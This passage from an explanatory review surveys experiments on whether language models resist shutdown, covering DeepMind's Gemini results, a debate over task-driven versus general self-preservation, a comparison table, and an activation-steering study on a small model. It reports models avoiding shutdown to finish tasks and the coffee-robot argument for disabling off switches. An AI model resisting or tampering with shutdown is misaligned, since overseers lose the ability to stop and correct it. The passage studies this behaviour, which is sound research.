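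The last row comes closest to a direct test of the coffee model. All three models accepted shutdown once their task was over, as LeCun's point about a robot that has delivered its coffee would suggest. A strong tendency to keep running should have led to resistance here, and also when the model was told that it would be wiped, but neither version produced any.

Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. In 33 per cent of failures without the advance warning and 89 per cent of those with it, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. One researcher compared the model to someone in an escape room who hears that picking up the key will end the game and thinks this is another puzzle.

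Some commenters disputed this reading. One argued that the instruction to allow shutdown was hardly ambiguous, because somebody told to do a maths quiz, and to let go of the pen if anyone tries to take it, would not hide the pen. Another said the results show that the model can infer that staying on helps it complete its task, but gives explicit instructions more weight. On this view, an instruction about shutdown prevents one unwanted way of completing the task, and the same reasoning will lead the model to others that nobody has thought to forbid.

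In its reply, the DeepMind side distinguished two kinds of behavior that people call self-preservation. A model may resist because shutdown would stop the task it has just received, or because training has left it with a general tendency to keep itself running. The DeepMind side accepted that the experiment fits the first explanation but said it offers no evidence of the second. The critic answered that a model can resist without a general tendency. If it concludes anew in every session that staying on helps, it will resist in every session, whatever its task.

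The coffee robot example supports the critic on that point, because the robot disables its switch without any wish to survive. But the two still disagree about how worrying the behaviour is. The DeepMind researcher thought the worst cases would be fairly tractable to avoid if people can set a model's goals and limits in plain language. The critic expected longer and harder training to strengthen the reasoning until such instructions no longer restrain it. Grok 4's 2 per cent result under the strongest wording is compatible with either view.

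### The effort that nobody varied

In the coffee model, what the robot does with its stop button depends on how much it loses by tampering, how much finishing the task is worth and how often the operator is wrong. If an agent is instructed to allow shutdown, the weight it gives that instruction also matters. The experiments cover these four factors very unevenly.

| Experiment | What tampering loses | Value of finishing | Clarity of the instruction |
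|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues | fixed at 4 points | fixed at 50 points | no instruction |
| Schlatter and colleagues | no stated price | one kind of task | from no request to top priority |
| Google DeepMind | no stated price | task unfinished or finished | from no request to top priority |
| Biyani and colleagues | no chance to tamper | early or late in the work | six wordings, signed or unsigned |
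| Zhang and colleagues | no stated price | how likely the work is to fail without the agent | how much freedom the agent has |

None of these tests varied how much an agent loses by tampering. The closest is Cullen and colleagues' test of the speech-writing models, which stated how many points a model would lose by influencing its shutdown. The size of this loss determines most of the coffee robot's behaviour, and varying it would also help to separate the two disputed explanations. Suppose that the remaining maths problems are worth 10 points and that a model loses a stated number of points by avoiding shutdown. A model that cares only about the task should stop resisting once that loss exceeds 10 points. One that also values staying on should still resist at somewhat larger losses, and the extra points it gives up would measure how much it values staying on.

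### Steering a small model towards stopping

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) used activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes as it answers, rather than changing what the model is told, as the experiments above did. In each scenario, a small language model chose either STOP, which accepts a shutdown, or KEEP, which leaves the process running. Davaripour calculated which change in one of the model's layers would most favour KEEP over STOP, then applied a change in the opposite direction.

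A separate classifier first checked whether the scenario was about shutdown. If it was, and the model preferred KEEP, the program tried the push at five strengths and used the weakest one that changed the answer to STOP without making the model favour an unrelated word. If none worked, it left the answer unchanged. Davaripour chose this procedure from 160 candidates using training scenarios, then tested it on new scenarios, presenting the two answers to each in both orders.

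The push changed 2 of 39 eligible answers in the first test, 2 of 84 in the second, and none of the 272 answers to questions unrelated to shutdown. In the second test, the share of shutdown questions answered with STOP rose from 39.6 to 40.6 per cent. All four changes came in scenarios about shutting down the model itself. In each, the model had already chosen STOP when the answers appeared in the other order, so the push removed an inconsistency rather than overcoming a settled preference.

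The method is precise but rarely works. Davaripour suggests that one direction may not capture every kind of shutdown response, and notes that a fair comparison would give another method the same five attempts. The study measures only which answer the model prefers. No process was running, the model had no task to finish, and it could not tamper with anything, so a change from KEEP to STOP doesn't show that an agent with unfinished work would leave its off switch alone.
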